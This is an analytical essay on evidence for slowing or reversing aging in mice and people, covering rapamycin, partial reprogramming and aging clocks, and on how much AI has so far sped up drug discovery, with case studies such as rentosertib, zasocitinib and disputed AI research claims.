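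The third account is the most pessimistic about reversal. The physicist Peter Fedichev, a co-author of Pyrkov's study of blood counts, argues that much of human aging consists of a huge number of small, random changes. Each has little effect, but undoing them would mean restoring countless details in trillions of cells with no record of their original state. Medicine might slow or stop the build-up of disorder but be unable to reverse most of it. Fedichev also thinks that mice age in a different and more treatable way, which would make mouse experiments a poor guide to human aging.

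All three could be partly right, and their relative importance could differ between organs. Damage probably matters most in the lens of the eye, which holds proteins that have to last a lifetime. Regulation may matter more in a nerve cell that has survived an injury but stopped working properly.

### Rapamycin

Rapamycin has the best record of any drug tested against aging in mice. Doctors use it to suppress the immune system after organ transplants. It inhibits mTOR, a protein that makes cells grow when nutrients are plentiful. With less mTOR activity, cells build less and recycle more of their own worn parts.

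The Interventions Testing Program, run by the US National Institute on Aging, feeds candidate drugs to genetically varied mice. In 2009 it reported that mice lived longer on rapamycin even when they started taking it at 20 months, which is old for a mouse. Lamming (2026) reports in *Bench to bedside* that median lifespan rose by 13 percent in females and 9 percent in males. Maximum lifespan rose by 14 and 9 percent, according to *Nutrient-Response Pathways in Healthspan and Lifespan Regulation*. When the program later tripled the dose and started it at nine months, the median gains were 26 and 23 percent.

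At least twelve other groups have tested rapamycin's effect on mouse lifespan, and Lamming calls it the most reproducible drug of its kind. In one 2014 experiment, however, treated males died slightly sooner than untreated ones, though the difference was small enough to be chance. An unhealthy control group can also exaggerate a drug's benefit, which may have happened with the largest gain in Lamming's table, 43 percent. The untreated males in that experiment lived a median of only 509 days and the treated males about 728, which is less than untreated males of related strains lived in several other laboratories.

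It is still unclear whether rapamycin slows aging or mainly delays cancer. *Rapamycin‐mediated mouse lifespan extension* notes that treated mice in the US program had less disease in the heart, liver and tendons at 22 months. Short courses late in life also helped old mouse hearts relax properly between beats, and the improvement lasted for months after treatment stopped. But a large study of male mice concluded that the drug mostly affected cancer and did not change the rate of aging. Lamming notes that nobody has tracked the frailty of individual rapamycin-treated mice through a whole lifespan experiment, which seems a surprising gap after 17 years.

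The drug also slows wound healing and weakens the response to acute infections. These effects do very little harm to a mouse in a clean cage, but they would be much more harmful to an 80-year-old in a hospital.

### Two drugs together

The most impressive recent result comes from the Max Planck Institute for Biology of Ageing in Cologne. In *The geroprotectors trametinib and rapamycin combine additively to extend mouse healthspan*, Gkioni, Nespital and colleagues (2025) combined rapamycin with trametinib, a melanoma drug that blocks a different growth signal from rapamycin. From six months of age, four groups of mice, each with about 100 females and 120 males, received trametinib, rapamycin in alternate weeks, both drugs or neither. The table gives the increase in lifespan over the untreated mice.

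| Treatment | Females, median | Females, maximum | Males, median | Males, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trametinib | 7.2% | No reliable change | 10.2% | 15.8% |
| Rapamycin | 17.4% | 16.5% | 16.6% | 18.3% |
| Both | 34.9% | 32.4% | 27.4% | 26.1% |

The combination raised median lifespan from about 815 days to about 1,100 in female mice, and from about 716 to about 912 in males. The groups were large, the untreated mice were reasonably healthy, and the longest-lived mice gained nearly as much as those at the median.

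Cancer could still explain some of this. At 24 months, about half of the untreated females and 70 percent of the untreated males had liver tumours, and the combination significantly reduced them. But each drug alone lengthened life without a significant effect on liver or spleen tumours, so delayed cancer probably doesn't explain all of it. The combination also reduced inflammation in the brain and kidneys. The share of females with inflamed kidneys fell from 64 to 34 percent.

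However, neither drug nor the combination improved endurance on a treadmill or coordination on a rotating rod. Mice given both drugs also had the high blood sugar, fatty livers and damaged testes that rapamycin causes alone. Another laboratory should repeat the combination experiment before anyone relies on the exact figures, although the rapamycin-only results agree well with earlier work.

### Partial reprogramming and its dangers

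Rapamycin and trametinib might slow aging, but the best hope of reversing it is partial reprogramming. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and colleagues switched on four genes in adult mouse cells and turned them into something like embryonic cells, which can become any type of cell in the body. The genes are called OSKM, for OCT4, SOX2, KLF4 and c-MYC. Partial reprogramming stops the process early, in the hope that a skin cell will become a younger skin cell instead of an embryonic one.

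Reprogramming cells too far in a living animal can be fatal. Several weeks of continuous OSKM activity give mice teratomas, tumours containing a mix of tissues, according to Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) in *Organ‐Specific Dedifferentiation and Epigenetic Remodeling in In Vivo Reprogramming*. Even seven days of activity can produce growths in the pancreas, liver and kidneys two or three weeks later.

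Shorter pulses seem much safer. In 2016 Alejandro Ocampo and colleagues switched the genes on for two days a week in mice with progeria, a genetic disease that resembles very fast aging. The treated mice lived a median of 24 weeks, compared with 18 for untreated mice, according to the review *Reprogramming*. Another review, *The long and winding road of reprogramming-induced rejuvenation*, reports that 35 rounds of treatment caused no deaths or weight loss. But one faulty protein causes these mice's disease, so it is unclear what the result means for normal aging. In middle-aged mice without progeria, pulses of OSKM improved performance on a memory test but did not lengthen life, according to *Cognitive rejuvenation in old rats by hippocampal OSKM gene therapy*.

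The best-known lifespan result in normal mice comes from the company Rejuvenate Bio. In *Gene Therapy-Mediated Partial Reprogramming Extends Lifespan and Reverses Age-Related Changes*, Cano Macip, Hasan and colleagues (2024) report treating male mice aged 124 weeks, an age they compare to about 77 in people. They left out c-MYC because it can cause cancer, and used viruses to deliver the other three genes, OSK. The genes were active only when the mice drank doxycycline, an antibiotic they were given every other week. Treated mice lived a median of 18.5 more weeks, compared with about 9 for untreated mice.

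The claim that reprogramming extends remaining life by 109 percent comes from this mouse experiment. Median total lifespan rose from 133 weeks to 142.5, or about 7 percent. The treated mice were also less frail, scoring 6 points against the controls' 7.5 on a checklist of health problems. The controls received salt water instead of an empty virus, so the experiment can't entirely rule out an effect of the virus itself. The team found strong OSK activity in the liver and heart but not in the brain.

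Other groups have since reported gains of a similar size. According to the Lifespan Research Institute, a single injection that targeted OSK at damaged cells raised the median lifespan of 18-month-old male mice by 12 percent and also raised their maximum lifespan.

Leaving out c-MYC lowers the risk of cancer, but cancer isn't the only danger. Eom, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Oxidative stress drives liver failure during in vivo partial reprogramming*, kept all four genes active throughout the body and found that mice died early without tumours. Their liver cells were under severe chemical stress and had partly lost their identity, and making cells younger doesn't help if they can no longer do the liver's work.

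Some of these experiments support Sinclair's account, at least for particular cells. OSK helps injured nerve cells in the mouse eye survive and regrow, but the benefit disappears if researchers disable TET2, an enzyme that helps remove chemical marks from DNA. The recovery therefore seems to depend on changing gene regulation. In another experiment, researchers completely reset cells from the abnormal kidney growths that interrupted reprogramming had caused. The cells then formed normal tissue in mouse embryos, which suggests that faulty regulation rather than broken DNA had made them abnormal. Neither experiment shows how much of ordinary aging in a whole animal results from faulty gene regulation.

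### Rapamycin and metformin in people

No trial has shown that any drug slows aging in people. Human trials of rapamycin have mostly been small and short, and none has measured lifespan.

The most promising results concern the immune system. Joan Mannick and colleagues gave people aged 65 and over low doses of everolimus, a close relative of rapamycin, for six weeks. The volunteers later responded better to a flu vaccine, even though the drug suppresses immunity at higher doses. In a later 16-week study, another mTOR inhibitor reduced the number of laboratory-confirmed respiratory infections but not the number of people who fell ill with respiratory symptoms.

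PEARL, the longest placebo-controlled trial that Lamming describes, lasted 48 weeks. Rapamycin had no effect on its main outcome, fat around the organs, though women on the higher dose gained lean tissue and reported less pain. The trial used specially compounded rapamycin, which delivered only about a third as much of the drug to the body as the same dose of a commercial version would, so the doses were much weaker than planned. In a 13-week trial of 40 inactive adults, people who took rapamycin while exercising could do fewer chair stands by the end than those on placebo, and one person taking rapamycin got pneumonia. The trial was small, but its result matters because old people need to keep their muscle strength.

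Many enthusiasts haven't waited for better trials. Lamming cites an estimate that at least 18,000 people take rapamycin on private prescriptions. A survey of 333 users found few side effects apart from mouth ulcers, but people who had serious trouble had probably stopped taking it before the survey. One New York doctor with about 1,500 such patients believed the drug roughly doubled their risk of bacterial infections.

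The evidence that metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, slows aging is weaker than its reputation suggests. In the US mouse program, metformin with rapamycin was not clearly better than the same dose of rapamycin alone. The longest randomised evidence in people without diabetes comes from the Diabetes Prevention Program, an American trial in adults at high risk of the disease. After about 21 years, the metformin group had no fewer deaths than the placebo group, although some of the placebo group had started taking metformin by then. Nir Barzilai and colleagues have proposed a metformin trial called TAME, which would follow about 3,000 people in their late sixties and seventies for six years. They spent years looking for funding, and even if the trial started now, it would not produce results before the 2030s.

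### The first human trial of partial reprogramming

Life Biosciences' treatment, ER-100, uses the same three genes as the old-mouse experiment but delivers them only to the eye. The company received permission for a trial in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026) and announced its first patient in June. Doctors inject a virus carrying the genes into one eye, and the patient takes doxycycline daily for eight weeks to switch the genes on. According to The News International's *Can aging be reversed?*, the company planned to treat about 12 people with glaucoma and 6 with a condition in which poor blood flow suddenly damages the optic nerve. Researchers will follow them for five years, partly to watch for cancer.

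The eye is a sensible place to start because it is small and enclosed, so little of the virus escapes. In mice, OSK stayed active in the retina for more than 20 months without causing tumours, and animals with glaucoma recovered some vision.

The first results, from three people with glaucoma, came out on 8 October 2026. Life Biosciences (2026) said none had a serious side effect in the first 56 days, and a safety board recommended tripling the dose for the next patients. In two of the three, at least 28 percent of the points on a standard map of the visual field improved by more than 4 decibels, which means these patients could detect a light about 2.5 times dimmer than before at those points.

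The "may" in the title of *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026) is justified. Scores on this test vary from day to day, especially in damaged eyes, and people often improve with practice. Patients and doctors also knew who was getting the treatment. Two improvements out of three are a reason to continue, but a controlled trial in which patients don't know whether they got ER-100 would provide much stronger evidence.

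Even a clear success would treat only one disease. OSK may help an ailing nerve cell recover, but it can't revive a cell that glaucoma has already killed. Treating the whole body would also take far more virus. The dose that Cano Macip and colleagues gave their mice, scaled by weight to a 70-kilogram person, is about 21,000 times the first dose of ER-100. In some other gene therapy trials, very high doses of similar viruses have killed patients.

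### How aging clocks work

An aging clock estimates a person's age from a sample of blood or tissue. To build the usual kind, researchers take samples from people of known ages and measure methylation, a chemical mark on DNA, at many thousands of places. A program then looks for the places whose marks best predict age, and gives each one a weight. In simplified form,

estimated age = *b*₀ + *b*₁*m*₁ + *b*₂*m*₂ + … + *b*ₙ*m*ₙ

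where each *m* is the share of DNA copies with a mark at one place and each *b* is its weight. If a 60-year-old gets a reading of 65, researchers say that her epigenetic age is five years ahead of her real age.

An aging clock that predicted everyone's real age perfectly would be useless for medicine, because it would give the same reading to a healthy 60-year-old and a dying one. The useful information is the difference between a person's clock reading and real age. Riccardo Marioni and colleagues reported in 2015 that, among older people of the same age and sex, those whose clock readings were five years above their real age had a 21 percent higher risk of death. Five more years of real age raise the risk by about 50 percent in the American life table, so an extra year on that clock raised the risk less than half as much as an extra year of real age. Researchers train newer clocks on health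 and deaths instead of age, and these clocks generally predict death better.

A clock that predicts death may still not show whether a treatment works. A treatment could lower the reading by changing only marks that play no part in decline, which would leave the patient no healthier. Blood clocks have another problem, because blood contains several types of white cell with different marks. A drug that changes the mix can change the reading without making any cell younger.

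Epigenetic clock readings are especially hard to interpret after reprogramming. A fully reprogrammed cell has a reading close to zero, the best possible score, yet a body full of such cells would grow teratomas. The review *Cell Reprogramming* reports that short treatments have lowered the readings of several types of aged human cell and restored some of the regenerative ability of old muscle stem cells. The muscle result is better evidence of rejuvenation than the lower readings, because reprogramming directly resets the epigenetic marks that the clocks measure.

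Doctors have made this type of mistake before. Heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The drugs improved the heart tracings, but in a later large trial, more patients died on the drugs than on placebo.

Clocks are still useful for choosing what to test. The Brighter Side's *Harvard study finds a single gene extended median lifespan by 14%* describes a clock that estimates age from the activity of 292 genes in skin cells. Its average error was 9.6 years, so a single reading is a poor guide to one person's age. Researchers used it, along with other measurements, to screen 89 genes, and picked one called SRSF1. They then tested its effect on lifespan directly. Among 19 old female mice, median lifespan rose from 778 to 886 days. The experiment was small, and untreated females in several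 of the rapamycin studies also lived about 886 days.

### Why measurement limits the speed of learning

Any researcher, human or AI, can learn only as fast as experiments produce results. Cano Macip and colleagues still call time to death the gold standard measure in aging experiments. Measuring it takes about three weeks in nematode worms, 70 days in fruit flies and between six months and three years in mice. In people it takes decades, and even a trial that counts deaths in a large group of 70-year-olds needs years if the drug only slows aging.

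Worms and flies have short enough lives for an AI to run thousands of experiments on them, but those experiments can't answer some of the most important questions. A chemical cocktail that improved aged human cells also lengthened the median life of worms by 42 percent. But an adult worm's body cells have almost all stopped dividing, and worms don't get cancer as mammals do, so they are close to useless for testing whether reprogramming causes tumours.

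An unreliable aging clock wouldn't remove the delay, however many treatments an AI could invent. Suppose the AI proposes 10,000 treatments, of which 100 slow aging. The clock detects 80 of those 100, but it also falsely shows a benefit for 5 percent of the other 9,900, or 495 treatments. Only 80 of the 575 apparent successes, about 14 percent, are real. A million proposals of the same quality would produce a hundred times as many apparent successes, but still only about 14 percent would be real. The same problem applies to reprogramming proteins that AI has redesigned to work more efficiently.

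A superintelligence might propose much better treatments. If half of its 10,000 proposals worked, about 94 percent of those that appeared to work by the same clock would actually work. Reaching that point would be hard because an AI needs reliable results to learn which proposals are good, and the field has too few such results.

To test whether aging clocks respond correctly to treatment, researchers could give mice many drugs, take a clock reading after three months, and then wait to see which groups live longer. Drugs that fail to extend life are as important to this test as drugs that succeed, because a good clock should not respond to them. A quicker but partial test is possible in people. Some finished trials of blood-pressure drugs and other treatments kept blood samples and recorded who died, so an AI could check clocks against those data without waiting for anyone to age. But most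 of those drugs treat particular diseases, so a clock that passed might still fail on a drug that slows aging itself.

Measuring function often gives results sooner than using aging clocks or counting deaths. If a blind eye regains sight, researchers have evidence within weeks and don't need a theory of aging to interpret it. They are therefore likely to learn about reversing aging in single organs much sooner than about slowing it in the whole body.

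### What this supports for people

Slowing human aging a little is probably possible. Rapamycin extends lifespan in yeast, worms, flies and mice, and Lamming reports preliminary results in which treated marmosets (small monkeys) lived 15 percent longer. A trial in pet dogs is under way. How much people would benefit is very uncertain. A 10 percent gain would add about eight years to the average American life. If the drug mainly delays cancer, the gain might be closer to two years, which is what a cure for cancer would add for a 60-year-old. If the full effect of rapamycin with trametinib carried over to people, which is unlikely, average lifespan would rise from 79 years to about 100 to 107. But people would have to start treatment in early adulthood and tolerate the side effects for most of a century.

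No experiment has come close to halting aging in a mammal. The mice given both drugs still grew old and died, though the longest-lived died about a quarter to a third later than usual. If their aging had stopped at six months, many should have lived several years longer.

The evidence that aging can be reversed is good for a few mouse organs, such as the eye and the heart, very early for the human eye, and weak for whole animals. The 124-week-old mice that Cano Macip and colleagues treated lived another 18.5 weeks. Mice of that strain live about 129 weeks, so if the treatment had really returned their bodies to the age of six months, they should have lived about another hundred weeks.

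## The record of AI in drug discovery so far

AI played no part in discovering rapamycin or the reprogramming genes, but companies have used it to look for drugs for more than a decade, and patients have now taken some of the drugs it helped find. AI has considerably sped up the search for promising molecules, but clinical trials still take about as long as before, and there is no good evidence yet that drugs found with AI work in patients more often than other drugs.

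### Rentosertib, from target to Phase 3

The best-documented example is rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs. Half of patients die within three or four years, and the approved drugs slow the decline but don't reverse it. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target protein and to design the drug.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI was used to develop a drug for fibrosis. One program combined data on gene activity in patients' lungs, known protein interactions, and the text of papers, grant applications and trial records. It ranked possible targets, favouring new ones that a small molecule could reach, and placed the enzyme TNIK first. A second program proposed molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK, and chemists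 made and tested the best ones. The early versions dissolved poorly and broke down too fast in liver tests, so the team had to improve them to get a usable drug.

Ren and colleagues cite earlier work connecting TNIK to several of the signals that drive scarring, so the lead investigator of the current trial slightly overstated the novelty in saying that nobody had previously linked it to fibrosis. The new idea was to use TNIK as a target for IPF. Ren and colleagues had also tested their software by training it on old data and checking whether it picked targets that drug companies later took up. This test measures how well the software predicts which targets companies will pursue, but most of the drugs those companies develop fail.

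Insilico Medicine took about 18 months to get from looking for a target to a candidate drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF). Its paper *AI Meets IPF* says the company's projects now average 13 months, compared with 2.5 to 4 years for the industry.

In the drug's first trial in patients, a Phase 2a study, 54 people took the drug on one of three dosing schedules and 17 took a placebo for 12 weeks. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting what. The trial mainly tested safety, but researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can blow out after a full breath. According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, this volume rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day (95 percent confidence interval, 11 to 186). It fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the placebo group (interval,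 −116 to 76).

A gain of about 119 millilitres over placebo would matter to patients if it were real. But a rough calculation from the two intervals puts the true difference between about −10 and +250 millilitres, so the gain could be due to chance. Some of the measurements were also unreliable. Two patients' readings, one of them in the placebo group, differed by more than 600 millilitres between screening and the start of treatment. In a group of 17, an error of 600 millilitres in one patient moves the average by 35, which is more than the placebo group's entire decline. Insilico sensibly reran the analysis without those two patients, but the trial was still small.

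Seven of the 18 patients on the 60 mg dose had serious adverse events, compared with three of 17 on placebo. That difference could also be due to chance. But liver toxicity was one of the most common reasons for stopping treatment, so researchers will need to monitor for it in the next trial.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, which will compare rentosertib with placebo in 320 people at 47 Chinese centres for 52 weeks. According to Insilico Medicine, a similar American Phase 2a trial was already enrolling patients in 2025, and *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists its planned enrolment as 60 people. The table shows how long each stage has taken or should take.

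| Stage | Timing | Faster than usual? |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for a target to naming a candidate | About 18 months | Yes, by roughly 1 to 2.5 years |
| Phase 2a trial | June 2023 to August 2024 | No, ordinary for Phase 2 |
| Preparing for Phase 3 | August 2024 to September 2026 | No sign of it |
| Phase 3 and approval | Three to four years "under favorable conditions" | No, ordinary for Phase 3 |

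According to AJMC, the first safety tests in healthy people ended 30 months after the project began. Adding the time from June 2023 to the earliest likely approval, in late 2029, gives almost nine years, not counting any gap between those tests and Phase 2a. If the early work had taken as long as Insilico says is normal, the total would have been one to two and a half years longer. So AI has shortened the whole project by roughly 10 to 20 percent, about what the research-time formula predicts when only the early stages speed up.

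Insilico also says that rentosertib lowered patients' biological age on six aging clocks. This is weak evidence that the drug slows aging, for the reasons that apply to any clock. It is even weaker here because the company used aging clocks to help choose the drug's target, TNIK. A drug aimed at something the clocks measure could easily improve the readings without making anyone live longer.

### Do AI's drugs succeed more often?

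The most widely quoted success rates come from a 2024 analysis by Boston Consulting Group (BCG). According to ProMarket, between 80 and 90 percent of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, compared with about half of drugs historically. In Phase 2, the first real test of whether a drug works, the rate was about 40 percent, the same as for other drugs.

These figures come from very few drugs. BCG counted 21 successes among 24 molecules that had finished Phase 1, and 4 among 10 that had finished Phase 2. Four out of ten is compatible with a true success rate from about 12 to 74 percent. AI could therefore have nearly doubled the Phase 2 success rate or made it much worse, although people often cite BCG as evidence that AI's drugs fail in Phase 2 as often as any others.

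The Phase 1 advantage is also uncertain. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* cites a figure from the FDA, the American drug regulator, that about 70 percent of drugs move on from Phase 1. Against that baseline, 21 out of 24 could be luck. A small company with one drug and impatient investors may also be quicker than a large one to declare Phase 1 a success and move on to Phase 2.

If the pattern is real, it makes sense, because chemists have a great deal of data on which molecules dissolve, last in the bloodstream or poison the liver, so AI can learn to avoid bad ones. Success in Phase 2 depends mostly on whether blocking the target helps people with the disease, and AI has far fewer examples of that to learn from. The Phase 1 gain would still be useful, since at BCG's rates about 35 of every 100 AI drugs entering trials would reach Phase 3, compared with 20 at the historical rates.

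The latest count, cited in IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), comes from an analysis presented at a cancer conference this year. It found 117 AI-enabled drugs that had entered human trials, of which 60 had completed Phase 1 but only eight had completed Phase 2. These figures don't show how many of the drugs succeeded, so they don't settle the matter. The Phase 2 total is also lower than BCG's from two years earlier, presumably because the two groups define AI drugs differently.

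Several drugs developed with AI have failed. DSP-1181, usually described as the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, took less than 12 months of early research instead of the usual four and a half years, but its developers dropped it two years later. BEN-2293, a skin treatment, was safe but didn't relieve itching or inflammation. REC-994 looked promising in Phase 2, where lesions shrank in half of high-dose patients and 28 percent of those on placebo. Its maker abandoned it in 2025 after longer follow-up failed to confirm the trend. Rentosertib's 12-week result may also not hold up over a longer period.

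No drug discovered by AI had won full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest is Takeda's zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes as designed with AI. Takeda expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027.

In a trial reported by HealthDay's *EADV* (2026), the psoriasis drug zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 36.5 percent of 301 patients within 16 weeks, compared with 13.9 percent of 303 patients on an approved drug that blocks the same protein. But the head of research at Nimbus, which discovered zasocitinib, rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". Nimbus used physics simulations as well as machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and biologists already knew that the target mattered in psoriasis. If the FDA approves zasocitinib, that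 will be good evidence that computers can help design a better molecule for a known target, but not that AI can work out what causes a disease, which is harder and matters most for aging.

### Eroom's law

AI is the latest of many technologies to speed up parts of drug discovery, and the earlier ones did less than hoped to increase the number of new drugs. In 2012 the drug-industry analyst Jack Scannell and his colleagues reported in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, after Moore's law (the steady improvement of computer chips), with "Moore" spelled backwards.

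Over the same decades, the cost of reading DNA collapsed, each chemist became able to make hundreds of times as many molecules, and robots took over much of the testing. Scannell's team offered several explanations for why output per dollar fell anyway, including that regulators became more cautious and that each new drug has to beat all the good older ones, which become cheap soon after their patents expire.

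Scannell's later work focuses on predictive validity, meaning how well a drug's result in a laboratory model, such as a dish of cells or a sick mouse, predicts its effect in people. In *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), he and Jim Bosley argued that raising the correlation between model results and effects in people by 0.1 can help as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many candidates.

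A simplified version of the calculation shows why. Suppose that laboratory scores and real benefits both follow a bell curve, with correlation ρ between them, and the company picks the candidate with the highest score. The expected benefit of that candidate, in standard deviations above the average candidate, is

expected benefit = ρ × expected top score

The expected top score rises slowly with the number of candidates, from about 3.2 for a thousand to 3.9 for ten thousand and 4.9 for a million.

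| Correlation with results in people | 1,000 candidates | 10,000 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.9 |

A company that tests a million candidates with a mediocre model (0.4) ends up with a worse drug than one that tests a thousand with a very good model (0.8). AI that only supplies more candidates moves a company to the right in this table, where the gains are small, while AI that predicts human responses better would move it down, where they are larger.

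Scannell also suggests why the models might get worse over time. When a model predicts human responses well, companies use it to find good drugs, then stop working on that disease because the problem is mostly solved, as with high blood pressure and stomach ulcers. That leaves the diseases with poor models, such as Alzheimer's. Models of aging seem especially poor, since nobody can yet say which laboratory measurement predicts a longer human life.

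But the decline stopped around 2010 and partly reversed, according to *Breaking Eroom's Law*, a 2020 paper that Scannell co-wrote. One likely reason is that genetics gave companies better information about which targets matter in people. That supports his argument about prediction, and it's also encouraging for AI, because the trend changed when the information improved.

### What AlphaFold solved

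AlphaFold is the strongest evidence that AI can solve an important problem in biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and working out that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 Google DeepMind entered AlphaFold in a contest in which teams predict structures that experimenters have worked out but not yet published. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, and many of its predictions were about as accurate as the experiments. The company later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, nearly every protein known to science.

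AlphaFold's success doesn't mean the rest of drug discovery will be as easy. AlphaFold predicts a protein's usual shape, but many proteins move between several shapes as they work, and some have long stretches with no fixed shape. A newer version also predicts how proteins attach to other molecules, including drugs. Researchers still have to find out which protein to block, what else the drug will do in the body, and whether the patient will get better.

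Rentosertib's developers didn't need AlphaFold to predict the structure of its target, TNIK, because laboratories had already published crystal structures of the protein. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* says that the approach behind rentosertib can work when a target has one main shape that a drug can bind, so success with TNIK may not carry over to proteins that change shape a lot.

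Demis Hassabis, who thinks AI could compress a decade of pharmaceutical research into weeks, also runs Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet set up to use AlphaFold to develop drugs. Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. According to IntuitionLabs, the company had not put a drug into human trials by the end of July, and Hassabis had moved the date for its first trials from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026. A one-year delay is normal in this industry, but it does suggest that having the best structure predictions in the world is not enough to make the remaining steps quick.

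### Redesigned reprogramming proteins

The AI result closest to aging research came from OpenAI and Retro Biosciences, a longevity company, in August 2025. They used GPT-4b micro, a small language model trained partly on protein sequences, to redesign two of Yamanaka's four reprogramming proteins, SOX2 and KLF4. With the natural versions, usually fewer than one cell in a hundred becomes a stem cell.

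The model proposed versions of SOX2 that differed from the natural protein by more than 100 amino acids on average. More than 30 percent of the tested versions beat the natural protein at switching on stem-cell markers. For KLF4, the share was close to half. The best versions of the two proteins, used together, made the markers more than 50 times as active as the natural proteins did. Treated cells also showed less DNA damage after researchers deliberately harmed them.

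That's an impressive hit rate for such large changes. But the 50-fold figure measures markers in a dish. It doesn't mean that the cells became 50 times younger or that a treatment would work 50 times better. The main tests also turned cells all the way into stem cells, while a treatment for a living person has to stop well short of that to avoid tumours. A stronger protein could make it easier to go too far. The companies also had an interest in the result, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put $180 million of his own money into Retro.

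The work went quickly partly because researchers can see within days or weeks whether cells have switched on a marker. No similarly quick test can show whether the redesigned proteins can safely rejuvenate an old animal.

### The dispute over Claude's enzyme discovery

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, about 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. CRISPR, which is used to edit genes, also has repeats, so Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the new system might be able to edit genes too. Anthropic estimated that an experienced scientist would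 need weeks or months for such a search.

Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. The group hadn't published its findings but had shared key ones with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. He worried that Anthropic had used this material to train later models. The company replied that Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts" and that its biologists had no access to them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

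NDTV reported that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. Two groups can easily find the same thing in public databases. Mestre says his group made the discovery more than a year ago, so Anthropic could test the suspicion by repeating the search with a model whose training ended before that discovery. If that model also found the pattern, copying would not be needed to explain Anthropic's result. If it didn't, that would be weaker evidence, because an older model might just be less capable.

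For medicine, it matters more that nobody knows what the system does. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claimed only to have recognised the pattern around it. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, called the results very interesting but said they "don't demonstrate gene editing". The results also hadn't been peer reviewed. Even on Anthropic's account, AI produced a good hypothesis in less than a day, but people will need much longer to find out whether it's useful.

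### Why mathematics is moving faster

OpenAI faced a similar complaint the same month. The Irish Times reported that the company claimed to have solved a long-standing mathematical problem, and that a leading mathematician pointed out he had been using its AI to work towards a solution. Mathematicians can still check a proof when credit for it is disputed, and unlike testing a drug, this doesn't require waiting to see whether patients improve.

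On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, which also produced its September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reported that many came with proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. OpenAI warned that results without such a proof could contain errors. Even with a Lean proof, a person needs to confirm that the computer checked the statement mathematicians care about. Still, bringing 722 drug candidates to a comparable stage would take hundreds of trials and many years.

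Quick checking also helps an AI improve. A model can attempt a proof thousands of times in a day, learn which attempts succeeded, and try again. By contrast, Insilico has one result so far on rentosertib's effect in patients, from 71 people, and the trial registry gives October 2029 as the expected date of the next.

### Slow tests, missing data or old models

At least three explanations could account for the gap between mathematics and medicine. Tests in people might be so slow that good drugs already exist but don't have results yet. Biologists might lack the data that an AI would need to predict which drugs work. Or the drugs now in trials might come from AI that was too weak, in which case the gap will shrink as drugs from newer models arrive.

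Rentosertib shows why the last explanation has to be taken seriously. The project began at least 30 months before the drug entered Phase 2a in June 2023, so it dates from 2020 at the latest, about two years before ChatGPT. Nimbus also identified zasocitinib in 2020. Today's trial results reflect the AI of six years ago, and trial results for drugs discovered with today's AI may not come until the 2030s.

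These explanations lead to different predictions. If slow testing is the only problem, the newer drugs should succeed unusually often once their trials finish, even though they arrive no sooner. If the problem is missing data, the Phase 2 success rate should stay near 40 percent, even as models improve, until someone collects much better data on human disease. If the old models were too weak, each new generation of models should do better with the same data.

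It will take a long time to tell from success rates alone which is right. Analysts would need about 50 drugs that had completed Phase 2 to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 40 to 60 percent, and the conference count included eight.

Researchers could learn more quickly, without waiting for an AI-designed drug to go through trials, by giving several generations of models the same data and asking each to predict the results of a few hundred Phase 2 trials already under way, most of them for drugs developed without AI. If the newest models did much better than those from 2023, that would favour the view that the older ones were too weak. If every generation stopped improving at the same mediocre level, missing data would be the better explanation.

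Slow testing is clearly part of the answer, since it took up most of rentosertib's timeline. The Phase 2 results suggest that missing data may be another part, but this evidence is weak because it covers only ten drugs.

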